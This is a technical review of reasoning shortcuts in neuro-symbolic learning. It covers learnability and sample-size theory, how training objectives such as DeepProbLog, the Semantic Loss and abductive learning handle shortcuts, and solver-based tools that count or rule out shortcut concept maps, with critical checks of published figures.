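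The most serious gap may be the theory's assumption that the list of concepts is complete. Suppose some training images show a stop sign on an otherwise empty road, but the model's only concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian". The label is "stop", but neither concept is present, which entails "go". The model can fit the label only by predicting a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there. On such data the intended concepts no longer fit the labels perfectly, so a model that gets every label right must get some concepts wrong.

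## How many labelled examples does it take to learn concepts from sums and other partial labels?

The identifiability theorem does not cover finite training sets or models that get some labels wrong. Learning theory deals with these cases by comparing two error rates. The label risk is the probability that the model's concepts lead to the wrong label on a new example. The concept risk is the probability that the model gets a single concept wrong, such as one digit. Developers can estimate the label risk from ordinary test data, but they need concept annotations to estimate the concept risk. They would like a guarantee that a low label risk implies a low concept risk.

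This is not true in general. For example, the network that misread every digit in the toy addition task still got 99% of its sums right, so it had a label risk of 1% and a concept risk of 100%.

### Partial labels

In partial-label learning, each training input comes with a set of possible answers, one of which is correct. For example, a news photo may show one face above a caption that names three people. A learner can work out which name belongs to which face if each person's name appears with different names in different captions. The standard theory therefore requires that no wrong answer appear alongside the right one every time.

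A sum is also a partial label. The sum 2 leaves three possible pairs of digits: (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). But the wrong pair (0, 2) is a candidate every time the true pair is (1, 1), so the standard theory does not apply. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) developed a theory for such cases.

Each of their training examples contains k inputs, which are independent draws from the same distribution. One shared classifier predicts the concept in each input separately, and a known rule β derives the label from the k concepts. They call the rule k-unambiguous if k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another:

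β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

| Rule | Label for k copies of c | k-unambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of k digits | k × c | yes |
| Product of k digits | c to the power k | yes |
| Larger of two digits | c | yes |
| XOR of two bits | 0 for either bit | no |
| XOR of three bits | c | yes |
| Last digit of the sum of two digits | last digit of 2c | no (0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both end in 0) |

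When the label is the XOR of two bits, a classifier that flips every bit has a label risk of 0 and a concept risk of 100%. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a k-unambiguous rule.

### From label errors to concept errors

Let e be the probability that a randomly drawn image is a 4 and the classifier reads it as a 9. The k images are independent, so the probability that all of them are 4s read as 9s is eᵏ. When this happens, the predicted label is wrong because the rule is k-unambiguous. This confusion therefore adds at least eᵏ to the label risk.

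With n concepts, there are n(n − 1) possible confusions. The concept risk R_C is the sum of their probabilities, and the label risk R_L is at least the sum of their k-th powers. For a given concept risk, the sum of the powers is smallest when all confusions are equally likely, which gives

R_L ≥ R_Cᵏ / (n(n − 1))ᵏ⁻¹

or, solved for the concept risk,

R_C ≤ ((n(n − 1))ᵏ⁻¹ × R_L)^(1/k)

The concept risk must therefore approach zero as the label risk does, but it may shrink only as fast as the k-th root of the label risk. For pairs of digits, the concept risk is at most √(90 × R_L), so a label risk of 1% guarantees only that the concept risk is below 95%. To guarantee a concept risk below 1%, the label risk has to be about one in a million.

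The bound is this weak because it counts only examples in which the classifier makes the same mistake k times. When the rule is addition, a single misread digit is enough to make the sum wrong. Wang and colleagues call a rule 1-unambiguous if it has a position where changing the concept always changes the label. Addition has this property, but multiplication does not, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. They prove that if a rule is both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the concept risk, when small, is at most roughly proportional to the label risk.

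The sum of two digits shows why both properties matter. A classifier with concept risk R misreads exactly one of the two images with probability 2R(1 − R), and the sum is then always wrong. If the label risk is 1%, R must be below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The square-root bound keeps R below 95%, which rules out the higher range. A classifier that gets 99% of the sums right therefore reads at least about 99.5% of the digits correctly.

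### The number of examples

To guarantee a concept risk of at most ε through the general bound, a developer needs a label risk of about εᵏ/n²ᵏ⁻². By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples required is roughly proportional to the inverse of the target label risk. The sufficient number therefore grows like

n²ᵏ⁻² / εᵏ

multiplied by terms that depend on the flexibility of the classifier and the desired level of confidence. For ten digits and ε = 1%, this factor is a million when k = 2 and 10¹⁴ when k = 4. Halving ε multiplies it by 2ᵏ. For addition, the stronger result replaces the factor with 1/ε, which is only 100.

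These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but they don't predict what a typical network needs. When Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums with known weights, accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten digits per sum. In a harder version where the system also had to learn the weights, DeepProbLog reached 96% digit accuracy from 4,000 pairs of images. Ordinary supervised training on the same number of images, 8,000, with a label for each digit, was equally accurate, so in this case the weighted sums were about as useful as individual labels. Longer sums were harder for another system, NeuroLog, whose accuracy fell from 97% with two digits per sum to 61% with three.

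### What the data must contain

The sample-size guarantee assumes that the rule is correct, that some classifier of the chosen type can fit every label, and that the trained classifier makes no errors on its training labels. It also relies heavily on the inputs being independent, which ensures that examples with k copies of the same concept occur. If all ten digits are equally common, 1 in 100 pairs consists of two 4s, but only 1 in 10,000 groups of four consists of four 4s. The general bound depends on such examples, so it requires much more data as k grows.

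The toy addition data violate independence because a 4 always appears with a 5. If the digits 2 to 5 were independent and equally common, the network that misreads all of them would get only (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 4) right out of the 16 ordered pairs, so its label risk would be 75% instead of 1%.

The guarantee also depends on using the same classifier for all the images. If separate classifiers read the left and right images, and the left image always shows a 1 and the right one a 7, the classifiers can report 7 and 1 and still get every sum right. For separate classifiers, Wang and colleagues therefore also assume that each is right at least some of the time. They also require that changing the concept one classifier reports always changes the label, whatever the others report. The driving rule doesn't meet this requirement, because a car at a red light must stop with or without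 a pedestrian.

### Unrestricted extractors

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, study extractors that can map any input to any combination of concepts. They define knowledge complexity as the average number of combinations that a training label rules out:

D = average over the labels y of (number of combinations that do not entail y)

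If there are N combinations, D can be at most N − 1, which means that every label leaves only one possibility.

In the driving task with green lights included, six combinations entail "stop" and two entail "go", so a "stop" label rules out two combinations and a "go" label rules out six. If the two labels are equally common, then

D = ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4

The maximum is 7, and even a dataset with only "go" labels would reach just 6. Marconato and colleagues use a variant in which the car may go only on a green light, so one combination entails "go" and seven entail "stop". D is again 4 when the labels are equally common, because two equally common labels rule out half of the combinations on average, whatever the rule.

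Yang and colleagues prove that if D is below N − 1, some unrestricted extractor has zero label loss and infinite concept loss. The concept loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true combination. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any true combination that occurs in the data. If the merged driving model reports a lone pedestrian as a red light, its concept loss is infinite even if it is right about every image without a pedestrian. The theorem therefore shows that a wrong extractor can fit the labels perfectly, but not that it gets most concepts wrong or that training will find it.

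This is consistent with the guarantee for shared classifiers, because those classifiers are far more restricted. If all 100 digit pairs are equally common, addition has a knowledge complexity of 93.3, below the maximum of 99, although it has no shortcuts for a shared digit reader.

Knowledge complexity does not account for this difference in architecture, so it can be a poor guide to which rules prevent shortcuts. For two bits whose four combinations are equally common, the complexity is 1.5 for the rule "at least one bit is 1" and 2 for XOR, which suggests that XOR constrains the concepts more. But a shared bit reader trained on XOR can flip every bit and still get every label right, while one trained on "at least one bit is 1" can learn only the correct bits.

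Yang and colleagues obtain finite bounds by restricting the extractor's probabilities. In one version, the most probable combination may be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. The expected gap between concept loss and label loss is then at most

½ ln(N − D) + ½ ln N + ln η

For the driving task with D = 4 and η = 10, the bound is about 4.0. A model that gives all eight combinations equal probability has a concept loss of ln 8, or about 2.1, so the bound allows concepts that are worse than uniform guessing. A second version assumes that pretraining has already made every wrong combination improbable.

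Their experiments partly support the theory. They built six versions of digit addition with 30,000 examples each, and knowledge complexity fell from each version to the next. The digit accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks declined steadily from 39% to 7%. DeepProbLog was also least accurate on the last version (3%), but it was more accurate on the third (53%) than on the first (23%). Results often varied by 20 percentage points or more between runs, so the order of the intermediate versions is hard to interpret.

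### A unique solution

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, assume that the extractor already sorts its inputs into one group per concept and only has to name the groups. Pretraining can bring a network close to this point. Each group is then a variable, and each training example is a constraint on the names. For instance, the example 0 + 1 = 1 requires the names of two groups to add up to 1. He and Li prove that the task is learnable if and only if exactly one way of naming the groups satisfies all the constraints. This condition means that the shortcut count is zero among extractors that never merge concepts.

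Addition and multiplication pass this test. If the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 9, the test fails, because swapping 0 and 9 never changes the remainder. The correct solution and the swapped one differ on two of the ten digits, so the average concept error is at most 20% if all digits are equally common. If the label is the last digit of the sum, a classifier can add 5 to every digit and keep only the last digit of each result. It then gets every digit wrong but still predicts the right label, because the two added 5s make 10, which leaves the last digit of the sum unchanged.

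A task can have a unique solution even if its rule is not k-unambiguous. Suppose the label is the left digit minus the right one. Two copies of any digit give 0, so the rule is not k-unambiguous. But if all pairs occur, the label 9 identifies two digits, because only the pair (9, 0) produces it, and their differences from the other digits identify the rest. Wang and colleagues' condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every distribution, including one in which all the images show the same digit. He and Li also object that k copies of a concept may not be a valid input. For example, a Sudoku row cannot contain nine copies of the same digit.

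For learnable tasks, He and Li give the sufficient number of examples as

(1/κ) × ln(B/ε)

where B is the number of possible combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. With 100 equally likely digit pairs and ε = 1%, about 920 examples are enough. After that many examples, there is at least a 99% chance that every pair has appeared, so the learner has all the constraints. The number is small because the extractor can already tell the digits apart, which DeepProbLog has to learn from the sums as well.

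### Rules that hide some concepts

Even when the labels determine every concept, they can contain much more information about some concepts than others. In *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024) show this for a digit classifier trained on pairs labelled only with the larger digit. When all digits are equally common, zero is the hardest to learn, in both their theory and their training runs.

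The reason is that a zero affects the label only when the other digit is also zero. A classifier that reads every 0 as 1 gets the label wrong for only one of the 100 possible pairs, while one that reads every 9 as 8 gets it wrong for all 19 pairs that contain a 9. Both classifiers misread a tenth of the digits, but training penalises the second error far more often.

Balancing the labels reverses the order. If each maximum from 0 to 9 is equally common, a tenth of the examples have the label 0, which reveals that both digits are 0. If the digits are independent, about 32% of all digits are then zeros, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. The theory predicts that zero is the easiest digit to learn in this case. A developer who wants accurate concepts therefore has to consider both the rule and how often each concept occurs.

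Wang and colleagues obtain these results by calculating the highest error rate each concept can have at a given label risk. Their method does not require a k-unambiguous rule. Upreti and Belle (2025) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision* that the method generalises the 2023 bound on concept risk for two inputs, but not the results on sample size.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate the frequencies of hidden concepts from labels alone. For example, the frequency of zeros is the square root of the frequency of the label 0. Wang and colleagues use these estimates to adjust the classifier's predictions during or after training, which improved accuracy by up to 14% in their experiments.

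### When training misses the solution

The sample-size guarantees apply to classifiers that fit their training labels, but training may not produce such a classifier. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse a simplified model with yes-or-no concepts and fixed input features. It uses abductive learning, in which logical rules correct the model's predictions and the corrected predictions become its training targets. Gao and Jiang prove that training can settle on wrong concepts even if only the correct ones satisfy all the constraints. In their experiments, this also happened from random starting points.

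This failure occurs because the rules correct each example separately but all the examples share one predictor, so consistent mistakes can reinforce each other. The resulting predictions violate some of the constraints, so a developer can detect the failure by checking the predictions against the training labels. This check would not reveal a reasoning shortcut.

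## Does the way logic enters the training loss change the shortcuts?

The standard training methods share their deterministic shortcuts, but they differ in how they score a network that is unsure of its concepts.

### Four objectives

DeepProbLog maximises the probability of the recorded label y, which means minimising

−log Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept combinations c that entail y

At test time, the model returns the label with the highest total probability. This total can be a long sum, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the rules into a compact circuit before training.

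The Semantic Loss uses the same expression as a penalty. The network predicts the label itself, alongside the concepts, and training minimises

−log q(y | x) − μ · log Σ p(c | x), with the same sum as before

where q is the network's own label prediction and μ is a weight. At test time, the label comes straight from the network and the rules play no part. If every combination has exactly one label, the penalty equals DeepProbLog's loss. As Marconato and colleagues remark in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, the two methods then have the same effect on the concepts.

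Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into a fuzzy-logic function T. It takes degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and returns the degree to which the predicted concepts and the recorded label satisfy the rules. Training minimises

1 − T(p(c | x), y)

At test time, the method takes the most probable combination of concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

Abductive learning works backwards from the label. It looks for the combination ĉ that entails y and lies closest to the network's current prediction, and then minimises

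−log p(ĉ | x)

Suppose the network reads two digits as 2 and 4, but the recorded sum is 5. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4) each differ from the prediction in one digit, so the method picks one of them and trains on it as if a person had labelled the digits. At test time, the network predicts the concepts and the rules derive the label from them.

Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning avoid the long sum, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that both methods get stuck in local minima more easily.

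### Certain predictions

The merged driving model is certain that a lone pedestrian is a red light. "Red light only" entails "stop", so the sum in the first two objectives is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Fuzzy logic gives the same result as ordinary logic when every degree of truth is 0 or 1, so T is 1. In abductive learning, the prediction already entails the label, so the closest candidate is the prediction itself, and the network trains on its own mistake. The rules therefore do nothing to correct the merged model under any of the four methods. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic shortcuts.

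### Mixed predictions

Now suppose the extractor gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of one half each. The score for "stop" depends on the logic:

| Logic | Calculation | Score for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | ½ + ½ | 1 |
| Fuzzy, product | ½ + ½ − ½ × ½ | 0.75 |
| Fuzzy, Gödel | larger of ½ and ½ | 0.5 |
| Fuzzy, Łukasiewicz | ½ + ½, capped at 1 | 1 |

Probabilistic logic sums the probabilities of whole combinations of concept values, while fuzzy logic uses only a degree of truth for each concept and so loses the information that the extractor treats two concepts as alternatives.

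Fuzzy scores can also differ between logically equivalent versions of a rule. Suppose the extractor is certain of a red light and gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.5. Product logic scores "red light or pedestrian" at 1, but scores "both, or only a red light, or only a pedestrian" at 0.75. The probability is 1 for both versions.

Some fuzzy objectives thus penalise mixtures that probabilistic logic accepts. This makes the network's predictions more confident but not more accurate. In the product version of the example, raising the value of "red light" improves the score as much as raising that of "pedestrian", regardless of which is on the road.

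### Choosing one explanation

Abductive learning must choose a single combination, so its results depend on how it measures distance. Yang and colleagues begin with the simplest case, where the distance is always 0 and the method picks at random among the combinations that entail the label. An unrestricted driving model trained this way would learn to give each of the three "stop" combinations a probability of one third on every "stop" image, so its concepts would be useless but not confidently wrong.

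Picking at random among the digit pairs that fit each sum can train a shared digit reader to recognize digits correctly. If the data contain every pair equally often, the correct reading of an image fits every sum in which the image occurs, while any other reading fits only some of them, so the correct digit is picked most often. If a 4 always appears with a 5, this advantage disappears, because all ten digits are equally likely to be picked from the pairs that sum to 9.

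Yang and colleagues define shortcut risk as the concept loss minus the training loss. With N combinations and knowledge complexity D (the average number of combinations that a label rules out), they prove that random picking lowers this risk by at least

(N − D − 1) × ln N / (N − 1)

compared with the DeepProbLog objective. For the driving task with green lights, where N is 8 and D is 4, that is about 0.9. They conclude that abductive learning is more robust to shortcuts.

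The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it compares two training losses for the same extractor, with the same concept loss in both cases. For example, an extractor that recognises nothing and gives all eight combinations equal probability has a concept loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If "stop" and "go" are equally common, its DeepProbLog loss is 0.84 and its shortcut risk is 1.24. Its abductive loss is also ln 8, so its shortcut risk under that loss is zero.

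Another theorem concerns better distance functions. Suppose the method picks each wrong combination with probability at most κ, and η again caps the ratio of the network's highest probability to its lowest. The expected shortcut risk is then at most

η² × (N − D − 1) × κ

The risk bound goes to 0 as κ does, but κ is small only if the picks are nearly always right, and getting them right is the problem the method was supposed to solve. In the driving task with η = 10, the bound is 300κ, so it is still 3 when the error rate for each wrong combination is 1%.

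Their experiments compare four distance functions. The table gives the percentage of correct concepts in the first and last of their six digit-addition datasets, which have the highest and lowest knowledge complexity, and in the full driving task.

| Method | Digits, first dataset | Digits, last dataset | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 | 2.8 | 57.7 |
| Abductive, random pick | 82.2 | 31.6 | 77.0 |
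| Abductive, fewest changes | 80.6 | 19.5 | 76.9 |
| Abductive, network's own confidence | 89.6 | 4.0 | 78.5 |
| Abductive, pretrained concept model | 98.6 | 98.6 | 85.1 |

Abductive learning beats DeepProbLog here, though many of the digit results vary by 30 points or more between runs. Relying on the network's own confidence works well when the labels are informative but very badly when they are not, probably because the network then keeps reinforcing its early mistakes. The pretrained model scores the same on all six digit datasets, which suggests that its accuracy comes mostly from pretraining rather than from the sums.

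### Rules with a false premise

The rules discussed so far tie each combination of concepts to one label. Many useful rules are weaker, of the form "if P, then Q". Such a rule also holds whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it by never predicting P. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a digit classifier in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels of all the 6s from the training data and instead supplied the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6".

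Let a be the probability that the network gives to "9" for the rotated image, and b the probability it gives to "6" for the upright one. If we treat the two predictions as independent, the rule fails with probability a(1 − b), and the Semantic Loss is

−log(1 − a(1 − b))

Early in training, the network has seen labelled 9s but no labelled 6s, so a might be 0.9 and b 0.01. The rule then holds with probability 0.11. Training can raise this probability by increasing b, which is the purpose of the rule, or by reducing a.

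Training pushes the "9" score down about ten times as hard as it pushes the "6" score up, even though the slopes in a and b are about the same size, −0.99 and 0.9. This is because training adjusts the raw scores behind the probabilities, and a probability near 0 barely changes when its score changes. The slope in b equals a, so it shrinks as a falls. Once a reaches 0, the loss is 0 and the network has learned nothing about 6s, except perhaps how an upside-down 6 differs from a real 9.

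Li and colleagues found that, without the rule, the network avoided "9" for 27% of the rotated 6s. With the Semantic Loss, it avoided "9" for 97% of them and still recognised no upright 6. Networks trained with DeepProbLog or any of three other ways of adding the rule also recognised none.

Unlike the merged driving model's fault, this network's fault shows up on any labelled test set that contains 6s. But one model can have both faults. If the engineer of the driving model wrote only "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop", an extractor that never detected either would have zero Semantic Loss on every image. DeepProbLog, by contrast, splits the probability between the labels when the rules allow both, so the model would give "stop" a probability of only one half and could lower its loss by predicting a red light on the "stop" images.

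Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps track of how the network satisfies the rule. They rewrite it as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and minimise

τ × S(not 9) + (1 − τ) × S(6)

where S measures how far each part is from being true and the weight τ, between 0 and 1, changes gradually during training. The "6" output keeps receiving a signal as long as τ is below 1, even when a is small. In their test, the network recognised 97.7% of the 6s. But the cost is also zero if only the "not 9" part is true, so the remedy changes the course of training without excluding the empty solution. Marconato and colleagues add that it does not directly address reasoning shortcuts.

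### A test of both failures

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tests a method that writes the rules as a matrix. Each row is a rule, and each column stands for a basic statement, such as "the first image is a 2", or its negation. Multiplying the matrix by the network's outputs shows how strongly each rule applies. A forbidden situation triggers a "violation" statement, whose value training pushes towards 0.

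For the rule about rotated 6s, the violation is a − b, or 0 if b is larger. The slope with respect to b therefore stays the same as a falls, until the two are equal. Setting a = 0 also removes the violation, so Takemura and Inoue go too far when they argue that the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. Their trained network did avoid "9" for 78% of the rotated 6s.

They compared the method with the systems above, with DeepStochLog, which is based on probabilistic grammars, and with NeurASP, which calls a logic solver during training. They trained every network for five passes over 10,000 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. The next table shows the percentage of images of the unlabelled digit that each system recognised, first when that digit was 6 and then when it was 9.

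| System | Missing 6 | Missing 9 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Matrix method | 92.3 | 65.6 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 7.8 | 0 |
| DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, NeurASP | 0 | 0 |
| Remedy of Li and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

With this remedy, Takemura and Inoue's model recognised none of the 6s, whereas the developers' model had recognised 97.7% of them. Takemura and Inoue based their version on the published code, so the remedy may depend heavily on the training set-up.

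The experiments on reasoning shortcuts used addition with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine 0 and 1, but a network can still get the other two right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes every shortcut if the same network reads both digits. The largest version also adds 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The table gives the percentage of digits from 0 to 4 read correctly.

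| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Scores of 0.2% and 19.1% mean that the network did not fit the sums at all, although Takemura and Inoue interpret these low scores as shortcuts that those systems could not escape. Every reading that fits the four sums gets 0 and 1 right, and these make up about 41% of the test digits, so a score of 41% indicates a shortcut. Zeros account for 19.1% of the test digits, so two of the systems probably read every image as 0.

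The systems also had different rules. As printed, the matrix rules accept only (2, 3) for the sum 5, which is close to labelling the digits. NeurASP's listed pairs also include (3, 2) and (4, 1), and DeepProbLog uses ordinary addition. The matrix method scored only 41% on the four sums, even though its printed rules exclude the shortcuts.

The matrix method's advantage disappears when the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 9. With 25,600 examples, DeepProbLog read 89.5% of the digits correctly, the Semantic Loss 88.0%, Logic Tensor Networks 82.5% and the matrix method 63.5%. A network that fits these labels can confuse only 0 and 9 and so scores at least about 80%, so the matrix method must have failed to fit them in some runs. However, it took under two and a half minutes per run, compared with almost an hour for DeepProbLog.

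Takemura and Inoue also compared fuzzy operators on ordinary addition, keeping everything else fixed. Product logic reached 91.7% digit accuracy, the matrix method 88.5% and Gödel logic 82.9%. Gödel logic scores a conjunction by its smallest value, so only that value receives a training signal. Ordinary addition has no shortcuts when the same network reads every digit, so these differences reflect how well each objective trains the network.

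## Can shortcuts be counted or ruled out before training?

Counting shortcuts by hand is practical for toy tasks and for unrestricted extractors trained on every concept combination. For other tasks, researchers have used logic solvers to count the shortcuts.

### Counting with a logic solver

The program countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues released with their 2024 benchmark suite, rsbench, writes each concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones. The survey by Marconato and colleagues gives this matrix for the swapped driving model:

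| True value | Predicts red light | Predicts no red light | Predicts pedestrian | Predicts no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the unknowns of a logical formula, and each concept combination in the training data adds a condition. An empty road has the label "go", so neither "no red light" nor "no pedestrian" may lead the model to predict a red light or a pedestrian. A road with only a red light has the label "stop", so "red light" or "no pedestrian" must lead it to predict at least one of the two. The swapped model meets all such conditions. A model that recognises red lights but never reports a pedestrian fails, because it would predict "go" when there is a pedestrian but no red light.

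Every matrix that makes the formula true is a map that fits the labels, so counting the maps means counting the formula's solutions, a standard problem called model counting. For harder tasks, countrss uses an approximate solver, ApproxMC, which adds random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain to list, it counts them and doubles that number once for each condition. If 30 solutions are left after ten conditions, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰, or about 31,000. The estimate is within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

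Bortolotti and colleagues tried countrss on two rules for three bits, AND (1 only if all three bits are 1) and XOR. When the data include all eight combinations, 6 maps fit the AND labels and 24 fit the XOR labels. With a single training example, 192 maps fit for XOR, and 48 or 336 fit for AND, depending on the example's label. Each count includes the correct map, so the number of shortcuts is one lower.

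The figures are easy to reproduce by hand. Each predicted bit is paired with a different true bit, which allows 6 pairings. It can copy that bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate maps. With complete data, AND permits only the 6 maps that copy every bit, while XOR also permits maps that flip any two of the three bits.

Bortolotti and colleagues' conclusion that XOR is the more ambiguous rule holds only for extractors of this kind. For an unrestricted extractor, 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit AND, and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 fit XOR. If one shared network reads each bit separately, only one map fits each rule.

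### Why the count assumes disentanglement

In these matrices, each predicted concept depends on only one true concept. The survey explains that without this restriction, the formula would have far too many unknowns for current solvers. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, the matrix has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries. A table with a separate prediction for each of the two million concept combinations would need about 44 million entries.

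This restriction excludes the merged driving model, whose "red light" output responds to both red lights and pedestrians. Only two restricted maps fit the two-concept driving task, the correct one and the swap, while an unrestricted extractor has 27. The count from countrss is therefore too low for a network that processes the whole road scene at once.

The tool also needs the complete rules, the concepts with all their possible values, and the concept combinations that occur in the training data. It relies on the counting theorem's assumptions that the input determines the concepts and that each combination has one label. Someone who generates images by computer knows which combinations they contain, but the combinations in real photographs have to be identified. Bortolotti and colleagues say that countrss works for every task in their suite except BDD-OIA, the one with real dashcam images.

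Published shortcut counts can disagree with a direct calculation even for a simple task. In the digit benchmark with only even or only odd pairs, the training data contains 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) both give 49 shortcuts, but solving the equations gives 35. The sums of even digits allow six readings of those digits. The sums of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9) also allow six, because the network can read 3 as any digit from 3 to 8, and that choice determines how it reads the other odd digits. Together these give 36 maps, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts. Since 49 is 7 × 7, it probably comes from the older miscount of seven readings for the even digits.

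### Checking that no other map fits

A developer who wants a guarantee only needs to know whether the number of shortcuts is zero. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat this as a constraint problem, much as He and Li do in their test for learnability. The training labels supply the constraints, and any solution other than the intended map is a shortcut.

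A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values in a valid map and check whether the result still satisfies the constraints. If it does, the task has a shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping any two values in any valid map violates them. They prove that a task whose maps must be one-to-one can be free of shortcuts only if its constraints are discriminative.

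But rules can have this property and still allow shortcuts. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each symbol to be one step after the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy them. The test misses these shortcuts because they shift all three values rather than swapping two.

The full check uses answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for every solution that meets a list of conditions. The program first confirms that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then excludes that map and looks for another. If the solver finds none, the intended map is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

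A single alternative map is easy to verify, but proving that none exists may require an exhaustive search. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Each search in their experiments still took less than 0.6 seconds, partly because the searches stopped at 10,000 solutions. The table shows how many shortcuts the searches found.

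| Task | Any map | One-to-one maps only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 2 + 4) | 2 | 0 |
| Even and odd digit sums | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of rendered objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA (real and rendered driving scenes) | at least 10,000 each | at least 10,000 each |

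The last three rows use between two and eight hand-made examples instead of the training data, and the Kandinsky task has 8 concepts instead of 18. Fewer examples mean fewer constraints, so the full training data may rule out many of these shortcuts.

In Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's own table, MNIST-Half has no one-to-one shortcuts but two that merge digits. This contradicts their argument that considering only one-to-one maps is enough when it finds no shortcuts. Some of the systems that Takemura and Inoue trained on these sums learned a shortcut.

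The even and odd sums show the same problem. Their only one-to-one shortcut adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens digit from the result. The networks in the continual-learning experiments learned a different shortcut, which merges even digits with odd ones. A developer should therefore check all maps, not just one-to-one maps, unless something else prevents the network from merging concepts.

If the check finds a shortcut, a repair program picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended map, fixes that output to its correct value and searches again. Fixing one or two outputs was enough for the digit tasks, but BDD-OIA needed all 21. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino report that this procedure did not succeed within 100 rounds on SDD-OIA or CLE4EVR. This seems inconsistent with their description, because each round fixes a new output, and SDD-OIA has only 21 outputs and CLE4EVR only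 8.

### Shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino trace many shortcuts to symmetries, which are relabellings of concept values that turn every solution into another solution. If two shortcuts differ only by such a relabelling, a developer can treat them as the same fault. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that their definition assumes that all concepts share one set of values. The definition therefore doesn't fit CLE4EVR, where colours, shapes and materials are separate sets of different sizes.

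Xu analyses the possible descriptions of a single image rather than whole concept maps. With the default settings of CLE4EVR, an image is positive if its two objects have the same colour, shape and material. There are two colours, three shapes and two materials, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 descriptions satisfy the rule, and any of them gives a positive image the right label. Xu measured how many pairs of these descriptions cannot be turned into each other by relabelling.

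To apply the original definition, Xu numbered the values of each property and padded the shorter lists to three. Only one relabelling that changes anything then works. It swaps the first two values of every property at once: red with blue, rubber with metal, and cube with star. This links the 12 descriptions in 6 of the 66 possible pairs, leaving the other 60 (90.91%) unexplained.

If each position can have its own relabelling, red and blue can swap while the shapes and materials stay fixed. All 12 descriptions are then connected, and the unexplained share is 0%. Under the padded version, even the order of the shapes in a configuration file affects the result, because it determines which shape keeps its name.

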